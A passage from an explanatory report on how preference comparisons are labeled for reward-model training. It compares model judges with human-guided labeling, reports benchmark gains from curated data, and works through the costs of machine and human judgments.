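The developers tested several ways of labeling by comparing them with the verified human labels.

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
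| Language models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance mattered more than the number of judges. But this test favors the guided methods, because the annotators who made the verified labels also used language models and the same instructions.

Training results avoid this problem. In a test of one round of the process, filtering additional data with the unguided judges raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, even though this filtering already combined several answers from each of several models. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the judges similar human-labeled examples raised the score 0.9 points above the unguided judges' result.

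Human labels also helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and 3.2 with the full instructions and tools. The same people labeled a different set of comparisons for each test, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is hard to explain that way. For objective questions, better tools may therefore be a better investment than a second rater who cannot check the answer.

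The final 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. An experimental version averaged 88.6 after the developers added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Two of the judges in the ensemble, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 when used alone. A reward model can surpass individual judges that helped label its data because it also learns from human labels and can average out errors across millions of comparisons.

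Curation was necessary for these gains. A model trained on all existing public preference datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 scored by a model trained on the best single dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

In the same tests, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, scored 68.8. HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer2, which have several human judgments per item, scored 68.2 and 63.6. A dataset labeled by one model was therefore as useful as some with repeated human judgments, though the datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses.

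### What extra machine judges cost

The relative cost of a jury depends mostly on whether the comparisons already exist. If each comparison costs $0.05 to produce and each GPT-4o label costs $0.0011, as cited earlier, using six machine judgments instead of one raises the total cost per comparison from $0.051 to $0.057. A $3,000 budget covers about 53,000 comparisons instead of 58,700. If the comparisons already exist, as they did for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, six judgments cost six times as much as one, and the same budget covers a sixth as many comparisons.

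*AIR* gives some evidence against resampling scores, since a single score led to better results than the average of five, which cost more to produce. The jury experiments measured agreement with human labels and did not train reward models, so they don't establish whether a jury is worth its cost.

One human judgment costs $0.65, about as much as 590 GPT-4o labels. Before adding more machine judges, a developer could spend some of the budget on measuring how much the existing ones share errors. Two human judgments on each of 500 comparisons would cost $650 and allow the calculation done above for *TaP*. With only one human judgment per comparison, the developer could not tell a model's errors from ordinary disagreement between people.
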